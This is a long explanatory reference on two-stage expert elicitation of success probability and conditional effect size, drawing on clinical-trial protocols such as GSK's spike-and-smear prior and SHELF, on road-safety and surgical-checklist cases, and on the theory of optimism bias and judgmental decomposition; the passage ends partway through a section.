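# Two-stage elicitation of effect size and success probability for safety interventions

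## The effect if it works and the chance that it works

Two-stage elicitation is a method of asking experts how much a planned measure will achieve. The interviewer asks separately how likely the measure is to work and how large its effect will be if it does. A short calculation then combines the answers into a single estimate. The best-documented versions come from clinical trials, where statisticians often have to judge a treatment before enough patients have taken it. People who work on road safety, hospital procedures or the control of AI systems must also choose what to fund before they have results.

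An intervention here is any deliberate change meant to alter an outcome, such as a new drug or a new kind of brake. Its effect size is the difference between the outcome with the intervention and the outcome without it, in either absolute or relative terms. If a treatment lowers a death rate from 2% to 1.5%, the absolute reduction is half a percentage point and the relative reduction is 25%. An expert who has one scale in mind while the interviewer has the other will give a useless answer.

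The natural way to learn an effect size is to run a trial, and researchers turn to experts when there is no trial to consult. Soares, Sharples and colleagues (2018) note that evidence on whether a health technology is worth its cost may be limited or missing when a decision has to be made. Data are also scarce when a disease is rare or a trial recruits slowly. Even a drug with a long record presents a milder form of the problem. Dallow, Best and Montague (2017), in *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation*, explain that at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), earlier trials usually differ from the planned one in their patients, their length or the outcome they measured. No formula can determine how much those differences matter, so the company's statisticians ask people who know the field.

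Dallow and colleagues define expert elicitation as an interview in which experts answer a series of questions about an uncertain quantity, and a statistician then derives a probability distribution from the answers. The distribution gives the weight the expert puts on each possible value. Statisticians call it a prior distribution when it describes what someone believes before new data arrive. *Prior Elicitation for Use in Clinical Trial Design and Analysis* (Azzolina, Berchialla and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes priors based on expert belief from priors based on earlier data. In both cases, the analyst later combines the prior with the new results.

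### Combining the two answers

A single question about the overall effect (direct elicitation) leaves the expert to decide how to treat the possibility of failure, and the interviewer cannot see what the expert decided. Someone who has spent years on a drug may picture only the case where it works. At GSK, Dallow and colleagues found that when data were sparse, experts without careful guidance tended to describe the effect they wanted to observe instead of the one they believed in.

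Two-stage elicitation starts by fixing a success condition, a stated and checkable event that counts as the intervention working. The success probability, p, is the probability that this event occurs. The conditional effect, m1, is the average effect the expert expects if it occurs, and the effect given failure, m0, is the average effect the expert expects if it does not. The overall figure, the expected effect, weights each case by its probability:

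expected effect = p × m1 + (1 − p) × m0

Suppose a measure has a 40% chance of working, and that it would cut accidents by 20% if it works and have no effect otherwise. Its expected effect is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 0% = 8%.

An expert with these beliefs who is asked how far the measure will cut accidents could reasonably answer "by 20%", its effect if it works, or "not at all", the more likely result. The same ambiguity exists in official practice. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, defines a central estimate as the most likely value but sometimes allows an expected value instead. Here the most likely value is zero and the expected value is 8%.

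The 8% is also a result that nobody will observe, because accidents will either fall by 20% or stay the same. The 8% is the right number for an organisation that funds many such measures and cares about their total effect. A town that has to cut accidents by at least 15% learns more from the two separate answers than from their product, because a measure certain to deliver 8% has the same expected effect but no chance of meeting the town's target.

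Setting m0 to zero is convenient but sometimes wrong. If the measure would raise accidents by 5% when it fails, the expected reduction drops to 0.4 × 20% − 0.6 × 5%, or 5%. An interviewer who never asks about m0 implicitly assumes it is zero. The value of m1 is an average, since a measure that "works" might reduce accidents by 5% or by 35%. A careful interviewer therefore asks for the spread of effects if the measure works, as well as the central value.

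### Optimism, overconfidence and exaggeration

Optimism bias is a systematic tendency to overestimate future benefits. Forecasts must be too high on average to show this bias, so one disappointing project does not prove it. HM Treasury considers it established that officials have this bias, and tells them to lower their benefit estimates at the outset by an amount based on their organisation's past forecast errors.

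Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, retells a case from the Apollo programme that resembles the error two-stage elicitation is meant to correct. NASA's cost engineers estimated $10 billion. The agency's leaders objected to the assumption "that everything's going to work", so the engineers raised their estimate to $13 billion, and the leaders raised it again to $20 billion before taking it to Congress. The programme came in on budget. The engineers' first figure was for cost rather than benefit, but it has the form of a conditional estimate. They had presented the cost if nothing went wrong as the cost of the programme.

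Overconfidence is a different fault, though people conflate the two in everyday speech. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that psychologists had used the word for three things: overrating one's own performance or chance of success, believing oneself better than other people, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Here it means the third, which leads people to give ranges that are too narrow. When researchers ask people to estimate quantities such as the length of the Nile, with ranges that should contain the true answer nine times in ten, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

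Forecasters can be overconfident without being optimistic. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley examined 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968 and found that the forecasters were 53% confident in their accuracy but right 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). The same researchers saw little evidence of optimistic bias, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). Epidemic forecasts show a similar pattern. In the survey behind *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, fewer than half of the actual outcomes fell inside ranges that experts had expected to hold 75% of the time. Experts' ranges were too narrow for both COVID-19 and the 2014 Ebola outbreak, but the pandemic turned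 out worse than most of them had predicted, while the Ebola outbreak turned out milder than experts had predicted.

Moore and Healy report that people overrate their performance mainly on hard tasks, and tend to underrate it when the task is easy or success is likely. If that pattern carries over to interventions, estimates of p should be too high mostly where success is rare.

People also distort forecasts on purpose, usually to win approval or money. Flyvbjerg calls this strategic misrepresentation and quotes a consultant who once asked an engineer why the cost estimates always came out too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Results alone rarely show whether a forecaster was lying or optimistic. In Flyvbjerg's data, the benefits of rail projects averaged 66% of the forecast, against 96% for roads, and either explanation would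 produce such a shortfall. The distinction matters for the choice of remedy, because a separate question about failure may help an expert who had not thought about it, but an applicant who wants the grant can inflate both the effect size and the probability of success.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the interventions to which a well-calibrated expert gives a 40% chance of working, about 40% should work. A base rate is the share of comparable past interventions that succeeded, and it gives the expert a starting point for p. Flyvbjerg blames much of the poor record of large projects on planners who ignore base rates because they think their own project is unique.

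### What counts as success

Saying that an intervention "works" can mean at least three things: people adopt it, it functions as its designers intended, or harm decreases. Each can happen without the next, so an expert's p means little unless the interviewer has specified which one it refers to.

Antilock brakes make a good test case because their results are now known. The system senses when a wheel is about to lock and releases and reapplies the brake many times a second, so the driver can still steer. Before the brakes went on sale, an engineer might have put 90% on wide adoption, 80% on the brakes functioning as designed if widely adopted, and 50% on a fall in fatal crashes if both of those happened. These figures are invented but reasonable. They make p equal to 90% if success means wide adoption, 72% if it means the brakes are widely used and function as designed, and 36% if it means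 fewer fatal crashes by that route. The effect size has to be conditional on the same event as p. Multiplying the chance of adoption by the benefit that follows only when crashes fall would overstate the expected effect.

Adoption of antilock brakes (ABS) went well. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, expected that a new federal standard would soon put them on every new US car and light truck. The brakes also performed well in numerous tests by expert drivers, keeping vehicles stable and steerable and shortening stops on many surfaces. But in crash data for 1995 to 2007, the net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero. The estimate for cars was a 1% reduction, with a margin of error from a 2% increase to a 4% reduction.

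That near-zero figure combines gains and losses that roughly cancelled out. Among cars, fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals fell by 13%, while fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 9%, and by 34% on wet, snowy or icy roads. Kahane and Dang could not explain the rise. Some researchers have suggested that people drive faster when they know they have antilock brakes, and NHTSA mentions this possibility in another report on the disappointing crash statistics. Whatever the cause, a device that performs as designed can still do harm in some conditions, which is a reason to ask about m0 rather than assume it.

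Even "reduces harm" can't be checked until the type of harm is specified. Kahane and Dang found that cars with antilock brakes had 6% fewer crashes overall, counting both fatal and nonfatal ones, and this result was very unlikely to be due to chance. An expert's prediction of success would have been right for crashes overall but wrong, or at best unproven, for deaths.

Surgical safety checklists in the Canadian province of Ontario may have failed at a different point, because hospitals reported using them but deaths did not clearly fall. The World Health Organization had estimated that its checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year worldwide. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan et al., 2014) compared three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals introduced a checklist. Almost all the large community hospitals reported using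 it in 99% or 100% of operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications afterwards and three had significantly more. No hospital had a significant change in deaths, but this is weak evidence of no effect, because the median hospital did about 650 operations in the period and would have expected only four or five deaths.

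The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes an editorial by Lucian Leape, who argued that ticking the boxes prevents nothing unless the surgical team also performs the actions, and that without direct observation nobody knows how often teams did. On that view, the checklist was in place everywhere but used as designed in an unknown share of operating theatres, so the disappointing results may reflect poor use rather than an ineffective checklist. A forecaster who defined success as reported compliance would have recorded a near-perfect success and learned almost nothing about the effect on patients.

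### Whether asking twice helps

The rest of this reference examines whether asking twice makes estimates more accurate or only makes them look more careful. HM Treasury calls estimating probabilities "often challenging and subjective" and warns, when discussing one of its more elaborate methods, that probabilities for different scenarios can introduce "spurious accuracy". An expert may be as optimistic in estimating p as in giving the direct answer it replaces. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, the researchers who led the trials gave an average chance of 59.6% that a trial would reach its main goal, and 43.3% of the trials did.

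If m0 is zero and m1 is exactly right, a p inflated by that much would make the expected effect about 38% too large. That is a serious error, but much smaller than the error from ignoring failure and giving m1 as the whole answer, which would overstate the effect by a factor of 2.3. Asking for p separately helps less if experts already allow for failure when they answer a single question, and an expert who allows for it enough could be more accurate without the second question.

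## How experts are asked the two questions

Of the two best-documented protocols for two-stage elicitation, one comes from GSK and the other from statisticians at the University of Sheffield and the drug company Novartis. Both add a question about success to the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), an existing package of documents, templates and software for obtaining probability distributions from a group of experts. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, and they intend its documents to be clear enough for an untrained facilitator to run a competent session.

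### Running a session

The facilitator leads the interview and stays neutral about the answer. At GSK, a second facilitator takes notes and operates the software. The people who know most about a drug are often those developing it, or doctors who want it for their patients, so Dallow and colleagues try to include some experts with no part in the project, as well as a statistician who knows the earlier data. Morgan, Wason and colleagues reviewed 41 publications on elicitation for clinical trials in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), and note that the common protocols recommend four to ten experts.

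The experts first learn how to express a belief as a probability distribution and what the facilitator means by a "true" effect, which at GSK is the result an infinitely large trial would give. A real trial of a few hundred patients can give a poor result for a good drug through bad luck. Experts who allow for that luck when they describe the true effect will give too wide a range, and the later calculation will count the luck a second time.

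The facilitator also prepares an evidence dossier, a summary of relevant trials and other findings. Some researchers in Morgan and colleagues' review worry that experts then treat the session as a test and try to match the dossier, while others argue that preparation reduces bias. Morgan and colleagues favour a dossier because without one, each expert relies on whichever studies they already know.

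Each expert then gives a judgement without seeing anyone else's. The facilitator displays the answers side by side and asks the experts to explain them. The group then tries to agree on one distribution that describes what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This distribution need not match any member's own belief, so a specialist can keep a personal view and still accept that such an observer would give some weight to a colleague's argument.

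Experts sometimes fail to agree. In a GSK session on a rare disease, one outside doctor thought that investigators eager to enrol patients might reduce the patients' usual medication for a few months, so that they had enough flare-ups to qualify, and then restore it. Few of these patients would then get worse during the trial, even on a placebo. Another doctor expected the investigators to enrol the patients the protocol intended. The panel kept two distributions, and the company calculated the trial's chance of success under each. The team also reworded the entry criteria to reduce the risk of investigators adjusting medication in this way. Dallow and colleagues regard keeping two distributions as a good outcome, since averaging sharply opposed views can produce a distribution that represents nobody's view.

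### Turning a belief into a distribution

Suppose the facilitator wants to know what share of patients will respond to a drug. With the quartile method, the expert first gives a median, which the true share is equally likely to be above or below. The expert then gives a lower quartile, which the true share has a 25% chance of being below, and an upper quartile, which it has a 25% chance of being above. An expert who gives a median of 40% and quartiles of 30% and 55% thinks there is an even chance that the true share is between 30% and 55%. GSK started with this method and found that some experts misunderstood it. Their answers implied U-shaped distributions, high at both ends and low in the middle, which did not resemble their beliefs.

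GSK now prefers the roulette method for private judgements. The facilitator divides the plausible range into bins, and the expert distributes chips among them to build a histogram. Salsbury's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Assurance Methods for Adaptive Clinical Trials with a Delayed Treatment Effect*, recommends 8 to 12 bins and about 20 chips, each worth 5%. Four chips in the bin from 30% to 40% mean a 20% chance that the true share lies in that range. Experts find this intuitive, but the facilitator's choice of range and bins can influence their answers. GSK's experts also tended to build symmetrical, bell-shaped histograms because they thought statisticians required them.

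GSK elicits the group's distribution with the probability method, in which experts state the chance that the true value lies below each of three chosen numbers. Dallow and colleagues find that this method suits a discussion better. O'Hagan (2023), in *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, also teaches using quartiles or roulette for individuals and probabilities for the group.

Whichever method the facilitator uses, software finds the smooth curve that fits the answers most closely. The curve also implies probabilities the expert never stated, which might include a one in ten chance that fewer than 20% of patients respond. The facilitator reads these implications back, and the expert accepts them or revises the answers.

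### GSK's spike and smear

These methods normally produce a distribution with a single peak. Describing beliefs about a drug that might do nothing or might do a fair amount of good takes two peaks, and experts who are allowed only one tend to shift it towards benefit. GSK's statisticians have therefore used a spike-and-smear prior in several sessions.

Dallow and colleagues first ask experts for p, the probability that the drug has any true benefit. They then ask the experts to suppose that it does, and obtain a distribution for the size of the benefit. To combine the answers, they scale this distribution so that its total probability is p, and put the remaining 1 − p in a spike at zero effect (or at one, if the effect is measured as a ratio). In their hypothetical example, the chance of benefit is 60%. Of 1,000 effects drawn from the resulting prior, about 400 would be exactly zero and the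 other 600 would be spread over the range the experts gave. The paper uses the symbol w for the chance of benefit in one sentence and for the chance of no benefit soon after, which could confuse anyone following the procedure from it.

In one of GSK's case studies of this procedure, the company planned to test a drug, already in development for another condition, in a new group of patients. The biological case for it was strong, but nobody had yet tried it on patients with this condition. The panel began with the response to standard care and immediately split into three camps. Two experts who believed standard care would work were thinking of newly diagnosed patients they saw in primary care, while two who believed it would not were thinking of patients at specialist centres, for whom it had already failed. The panel agreed on a distribution once the facilitator said the trial was meant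 for the more severe patients.

The facilitator then asked for the probability that the drug would provide any clinical benefit, and the panel settled on 80%. Next, the experts gave their beliefs about the response rate if the drug helped. They estimated the response rate itself rather than the improvement over standard care because their best evidence was response rates for a competitor's drug. The final distribution put 80% of its weight on the response rate if the drug works and 20% on the response rate under standard care, the rate expected if it does not.

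Dallow and colleagues do not give the response rates, so this example uses invented ones. If the panel expected 30% of patients to respond to standard care and 50% to respond to a drug that works, an 80% chance that the drug works would give an expected response rate of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30%, or 46%. The expected improvement would then be 16 percentage points instead of 20. The case study ends before the trial, so it doesn't show whether 80% was a good estimate. GSK gives experts the industry's success rates as background and asks them to justify a higher figure.

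The 80% is the probability of *any* benefit, so a drug that helped one patient in a thousand would count as working. The second answer has to account for such small benefits. An expert who takes "supposing it works" to mean that the drug is worth prescribing will give a conditional effect that matches a lower p. The 80% also refers to the drug's true effect, which trials can only check indirectly, because a drug with some benefit can fail a trial and a successful trial can be a fluke. A company that wanted to score its experts would do better to compare trial results with the experts' implied chance of a successful trial.

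GSK's procedure also assumes that the intervention does no harm. The spike sits at zero because the experts in these cases thought a negative effect implausible. If an intervention might backfire, the facilitator must also ask what the effect would be if it failed. One of SHELF's apps lets experts give a probability for each of a variable's few possible values, then a separate distribution of the effect for each one. SHELF's templates guide a facilitator through the same steps, which they call the extension method. A panel on surgical checklists could use it to estimate how likely surgical teams are to carry out the checks properly, then how deaths would change if they did and if they did not.

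### When the benefit comes late

Some treatments also raise the question of when the effect will start. Cancer immunotherapies work by activating the patient's immune system, which can take months. Survival curves plot the share of patients still alive at each time after a trial begins. In CheckMate 017, a lung cancer trial, the curves for an immunotherapy and for standard chemotherapy overlapped for about three months before they separated.

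Salsbury, Oakley and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance methods for designing a clinical trial with a delayed treatment effect*, designed a sequence of questions for drugs with delayed effects. The facilitator starts with the question about success, asking for "your probability that the population survival curves separate at some point in time". Population curves describe all patients of this kind, not just the sample in one trial, and any difference between them counts as separation.

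For the remaining questions, experts assume that the curves separate. The facilitator asks "what is your probability that there is a delay before they separate?" and then how long any delay would last. The last question is about the hazard ratio once the drug takes effect. A hazard is the rate at which surviving patients die at a given moment, and the hazard ratio is the rate on the new drug divided by the rate on the old one. A ratio of 0.6 means that patients on the new drug die at 60% of the usual rate, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. Salsbury and colleagues considered asking about median survival times instead, but found that experts preferred hazard ratios.

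Their worked example concerns an imaginary trial of an immunotherapy against docetaxel, a standard chemotherapy, in advanced lung cancer. They invented the expert's answers too:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will the curves separate? | 90% |
| If so, will there be a delay? | 70% |
| If there is a delay, how long? | Median 4 months, quartiles 3 and 5 |
| What is the hazard ratio once the drug works? | Median 0.6, quartiles 0.55 and 0.7 |

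The answers imply a 10% chance that the drug does nothing, a 27% chance that it works at once (90% × 30%) and a 63% chance that it works after a delay (90% × 70%). In an equation in the 2023 paper, 70% is the probability of no delay, but in the worked example and the later publications it is the probability of a delay.

Software fits smooth curves to the quartiles. The curve for the delay has quartiles of 3.03 and 5.05 months and a median of 3.95, close enough for most experts to accept. A hazard ratio above 1, which would mean the drug is harmful, also separates the survival curves, so the fitted curve for the ratio allows it, but with a probability of only about 0.2%.

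Salsbury's thesis rewords the questions. The first now asks whether the treatment has any impact on survival, before it mentions curves, and the later ones ask directly for the quartiles instead of asking experts to consider their "uncertainty". Both changes are sensible. For example, a doctor could easily answer the original first question with a particular trial's curves in mind.

### From answers to a chance of success

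With this many answers, no simple formula gives the chance that the trial will succeed, so Salsbury and colleagues simulate it. The computer runs an imaginary trial as follows:

1. It draws a survival curve for patients on docetaxel, based on three earlier trials of that drug.
2. It decides whether the new drug works, with a 90% chance that it does. If the drug does not work, patients in both groups follow the docetaxel curve.
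3. If the drug works, the computer decides whether there is a delay, with a 70% chance that there is. It draws the length of any delay, and the hazard ratio, from the expert's distributions.
4. It gives every patient a date of joining, spread evenly over 12 months, and a survival time.
5. It stops the trial when 80% of the patients have died, and records the rest as still alive at that point.
6. It applies the statistical test that the real trial would use, and notes whether the result counts as a success.

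The assurance is the share of thousands of such trials that succeed. Step 3 draws the delay and the hazard ratio independently. If drugs that take longer to work also tend to work better, the simulation won't reflect this unless the facilitator asks a further question about the link.

Assurance differs from power, which trial planners traditionally calculate. Power is the probability of a statistically significant result if the drug has a particular effect chosen by the planners. In the lung cancer example, they calculate power by assuming that the drug definitely works, starting after exactly 4 months and with a hazard ratio of exactly 0.6. Under that assumption, power approaches 100% as the number of patients increases.

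Assurance cannot rise much above 90% here, however many patients the trial recruits, because the drug does nothing in one simulated trial out of ten. A test with the usual 2.5% risk of wrongly favouring the drug will turn a few of those trials into false successes, but they add only a quarter of a percentage point (2.5% of 10%). This limit comes from the expert's answer to the first question, so no trial design can lift it. Salsbury and colleagues found that the power calculation gave a much higher chance of success than assurance did at every sample size they considered. Part of that gap comes from the 10% chance that the drug does nothing, and part from the chance that the delay is longer or the effect weaker than the planners assumed.

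A limit of this kind also exists, less visibly, when experts answer a single question. Salsbury's thesis gives the example of a trial of a blood pressure drug with 63 patients in each group. Its power is 80% if the drug has the expected effect. The prior distribution is one broad bell curve centred on that effect, with 24% of it below zero, on the side of harm. Assurance is 58% and could never exceed 76%. Nobody had to state the 76% limit because it follows from the width of the curve, whereas two-stage elicitation requires someone to state and defend the number.

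The first question only helps if the expert answers it honestly. In another of the thesis's examples, the imaginary expert is certain that the curves will separate, so the first question changes nothing and assurance can approach 100%, as it would in a power calculation.

### Deciding when to look

Many trials include an interim analysis, an early look at the data that lets the organisers stop if the drug is clearly working or seems hopeless. Stopping because it seems hopeless is called stopping for futility. This is dangerous when the drug's effect is delayed, because the early deaths occur before the drug has had time to work.

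*Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (Salsbury, Oakley and colleagues, 2025) uses the same imaginary expert. A 600-patient trial with no interim analysis, run until 450 patients have died, lasts about 27 months and has an assurance of 75%. The drug works in only 90% of the simulated trials, so a trial of a drug that works would succeed about 83% of the time.

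They then added one interim analysis and varied its timing. Between 20% and 30% of the simulated trials stopped for futility whenever the analysis took place, but when it came after 40% of the planned deaths or fewer, many of the stopped trials would have succeeded if they had continued. An analysis after 20% or 30% of the deaths reduced assurance from 75% to 58%. An analysis at 40% gave an assurance of 60% and cut the average trial length to about 17 months. Waiting until 90% kept assurance at 74% but saved less than four months.

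Setting the chance of a delay to zero made decisions to stop for futility much more accurate, even though the size of the effect was as uncertain as before. In this example, the main danger in stopping early therefore comes from not knowing when the drug will start to work. A single estimate of the overall effect could not have shown this, because it would have combined the timing, the size and the chance of success.

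Ignoring a delay can also reduce the power of real trials. Salsbury's thesis reanalyses data from seven completed cancer trials, chosen because their curves seemed to separate late. One was planned to have 90% power, but the 3.3-month delay seen in its data would have reduced that to 49%. Salsbury acknowledges that the work did not compare any expert's prior with the result of a trial.

### What the protocols leave open

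Other researchers use many of the same tools, though often with less care. More than half of the 41 publications that Morgan and colleagues reviewed used some version of SHELF, and the roulette method was common. Only 22 reported training the experts (12 of the 14 on rare diseases and 10 of the other 27). Few explained how many experts they had chosen or how they fitted a curve to the answers. The review shows that these interview methods are widespread, but it does not count how many publications asked about success separately from the size of the effect.

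These protocols give facilitators little guidance on several decisions, including the order of the questions. GSK and Salsbury and colleagues both ask about success first, which makes experts consider failure before they imagine a benefit. This order is also logical, because experts must assume there is an effect before they can describe a delay in it. The risk is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number that comes up. An expert who has just given an 80% chance of success may feel obliged to describe a success that justifies that number. Neither group compared the two orders.

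The two questions can go to one panel, as they did at GSK, or to separate panels. One reason to separate them is that people who have watched many drugs fail may judge p better, while doctors who treat the disease may know more about how large a benefit could be. Separate panels would also stop an enthusiast from inflating both numbers. But the panels might have different events in mind. In GSK's case study, even experts in the same session were thinking of different patients until the facilitator noticed. Two panels that never met could make the same mistake without anyone catching it.

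The facilitator must also decide how to combine several experts' answers. Pooling averages their distributions, usually with equal weights. *bayprior* (2026), which describes a software package for this kind of work, gives an example with two invented experts on a cancer drug. One expects a response rate of 30% and the other 42%, with standard deviations (a measure of spread) of 8 and 10 percentage points. The pooled distribution has a mean of 36% and a standard deviation of almost 11 points, which is larger than either expert's because it includes their disagreement. GSK pools this way only when the experts' distributions largely overlap.

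When experts answer two questions, the result can depend on whether the facilitator pools their answers before or after multiplying probability by effect size. Suppose Ann gives a safety measure an 80% chance of working and expects it to cut accidents by 30% if it does, while Bob gives it a 20% chance and expects a 10% cut. Both expect no effect if it fails. Ann's expected effect is 24% and Bob's is 2%, for an average of 13%. If the facilitator averages the answers first, the probability of success is 50% and the conditional effect is 20%, which multiply to 10%. If Ann had instead expected the 10% cut and Bob the 30% cut, their expected effects would be 8% and 6%, for an average of 7%, but averaging the answers first would still give 10%.

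Multiplying first is the consistent method, because it gives the same result as pooling the experts' complete distributions. Averaging first is wrong because it gives Bob's view of a successful measure as much weight as Ann's, although Bob thinks success is unlikely. A facilitator who needs to report a single pair of numbers can weight each expert's conditional effect by that expert's p. In the first version of the example, this gives a 50% chance of a 26% cut, and the product is again 13%.

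GSK's panel avoided the arithmetic by agreeing on each answer through discussion and combining them once at the end. The same problem can return in another form, because people who doubt that a drug works may say little about how well it would work and leave that discussion to the believers. If each expert has answered both questions privately, the facilitator can check for this by multiplying each person's two answers, averaging the results and comparing that average with the group's agreed figure. If the group's figure is much higher, the group should have to explain what in the discussion justified the difference.

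## Theory: when the split lowers an optimistic estimate

Whether a second question about the probability of success lowers an inflated estimate depends on why the estimate was inflated. The question should help an expert who forgot to consider failure more than one who badly wants the intervention to work.

### Why direct answers run high

Hope is the most obvious cause of optimistic estimates. Dallow and colleagues advise facilitators to listen for hope in the experts' language, ask for the scientific reasons behind each belief, and record conflicts of interest where everyone can see them. A facilitator can do all of this without splitting the question.

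An estimate can also be too optimistic because the expert considers only the case in which the intervention works. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, describe a doctor who was planning a trial of an existing drug for high-risk coronavirus patients. The doctor assumed that the drug would raise survival by 25 percentage points, so 126 patients would give the trial 80% power. The doctor called this assumption conservative but accepted that the drug might not work. The statisticians suggested a larger trial that could detect a 10-point improvement. The doctor saw no need for one, reasoning that if the drug worked, its effect would be large.

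The doctor had given a conditional effect, and asking about p would have shown that. At even odds of success, the expected effect would have been 12.5 points, which would still have been the wrong number for planning the trial. If the drug either saves 25 patients in 100 or does nothing, 126 patients is a sensible size. Planning for 12.5 points would require about four times as many patients, to detect an effect that nobody thinks the drug has. The 126-patient plan's weakness is that it ignores effects between 0 and 25 points. A hospital deciding how much to pay for the drug, however, would need the 12.5-point figure.

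The shape of the distribution can also push an answer up. An expert might see a 40% chance that a drug does nothing and a 60% chance that it helps by about 10 points, give or take 3, which averages to 6. A bell curve with the same average and spread puts 13% of its weight below zero, where the drug does harm. If the expert thinks harm is implausible and wants no more than 2% there, they have to move the centre from 6 to about 11 or make the curve much narrower. The first change makes the estimate too optimistic, and the second makes it overconfident because it almost removes the 40% chance of no effect.

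Software can cut the curve off at zero, but Dallow and colleagues find that this may still leave too little weight near zero or put the most likely value in the wrong place. The spike-and-smear prior solves this problem directly. The split deals with this cause more reliably than the others described here because the problem comes from the form of the answer, not from the expert's judgement.

Experts may also start from inflated evidence. Journals are more likely to publish statistically significant results, and a small study usually reaches significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect. Gelman and colleagues warn that experts who rely on published results will therefore overestimate effects too. This bias mostly affects m1, the effect if the intervention works, and asking about p does not correct it.

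### Two optimistic answers multiply

If the intervention has no effect when it fails, the split estimate is the stated probability times the stated conditional effect. Write p̂ and m̂1 for the expert's answers and p and m1 for the correct values. Then

split estimate ÷ true expected effect = (p̂ ÷ p) × (m̂1 ÷ m1)

Say a safety measure has a 30% chance of working and would cut accidents by 20% if it did, so its expected cut is 6%. An optimistic expert gives a 50% chance and a 25% cut. The probability is too high by a factor of 1.67 and the cut by a factor of 1.25. Multiplying the expert's two answers gives a split estimate of 12.5%, a little more than twice the true value.

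That is better than a direct answer of 15% and worse than a direct answer of 8%. If the same expert estimates 25% for a measure that works, a direct answer of 15% already includes a discount for failure, equivalent to multiplying by 0.6. A direct answer of 8% is equivalent to multiplying by 0.32. The split lowers the estimate when the expert's stated probability of success, p̂, is smaller than the implicit multiplier in the direct answer. An expert whose direct answer is 25% has applied no discount, so any p̂ below 100% lowers the estimate.

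A lower estimate is not always more accurate. If the expert overcorrects and gives a 10% chance of success, the split estimate is 2.5%, which is further from the true 6% than the direct answer of 8%.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, describe the same danger for any estimate made by multiplying parts. Two parts that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). The paper lists three conditions that favour splitting: the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are relatively easier, and errors in the parts do not tend to go in the same direction. Errors in opposite directions offset each other. For example, an expert who gives a 20% chance and a 25% cut gets both wrong, but their product, 5%, is close to the true 6%.

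Optimism makes offsetting errors less likely because it often raises both p̂ and m̂1. The trial leaders described earlier overestimated their chance of success by a factor of 1.38. If people like them exaggerated the conditional effect by the same factor, the product would be almost twice the true value.

One way to avoid this is to set one of the two numbers without asking the expert. In a case study described by Dallow and colleagues, Walley and colleagues asked experts only how large a compound's effect would be if it was active, then assigned a 60% chance to no effect, which they considered comparable with the industry's failure rate at that stage. In the accident example, a fixed 40% chance of success would reduce the expert's estimate from 12.5% to 10%. The drawback is that a promising compound gets the same p as a poor one. GSK lets experts argue for a higher figure, which uses their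 knowledge of the particular drug but also lets their optimism influence p again.

The formula also assumes that failure is harmless. If the safety measure raised accidents by 5% when it failed, its true expected effect would be 2.5%, and the estimate of 12.5% would be five times too high.

### Answers that vary from day to day

Experts are also inconsistent. The same person might say 30% on Monday and 40% on Thursday without having learned anything. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) derives a formula for this random error in a probability assembled from several answers and compares it with the error in a single direct answer. In the paper's model, the benefit of splitting depends on the characteristics of the component answers.

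The same reasoning applies to an expected effect. Suppose that in the accident example the expert's answers typically vary by 10 percentage points around the correct 30% chance and by 4 points around the correct 20% cut. If the two errors are independent, the estimate varies by about 2.4 points around its average of 6. A direct question would give steadier results if its answers varied by less than 2.4 points.

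Most of the variation comes from the probability, p. An error in p changes the estimate by that error times the gap between m1 and m0, so here a 10-point error moves the estimate by 2 points. If the two cases were closer together, say a cut of 20% in a dry year and 16% in a wet one, the same error would move it by only 0.4 points. Errors in the two conditional estimates would also partly cancel in the average. Splitting by weather would therefore remove a good deal of random error. Splitting by success and failure makes the gap large and leaves the result sensitive to p, which experts may find hardest to estimate. However, the effect given failure is sometimes known to be zero, in which case it adds no error.

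Splitting a forecast into more cases does not necessarily improve it. Andradóttir and Bier (1997), in *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting*, studied forecasts that weight the average for each case by its probability, which generalizes the two-stage calculation to any number of cases. Earlier analyses had assumed that experts would answer just as precisely however many cases they had to consider. Andradóttir and Bier called this assumption unreasonable and showed that it was mathematically impossible for some quantities in the model. Under more realistic assumptions, they found that splitting was never worthwhile in some situations, always worthwhile in others, and in others worthwhile only when the number of cases was close to optimal.

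Asking more people reduces random error but not shared optimism. Averaging the estimates of eight independent experts would reduce the typical variation from 2.4 points to less than 1. If all eight tended to say 50% and 25%, their average would still be near 12.5%.

### Where the success condition sits

A facilitator can change the split estimate without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose an expert thinks a measure has a 50% chance of doing nothing, a 30% chance of cutting accidents by 5% and a 20% chance of cutting them by 20%. The expected reduction is 0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.5%.

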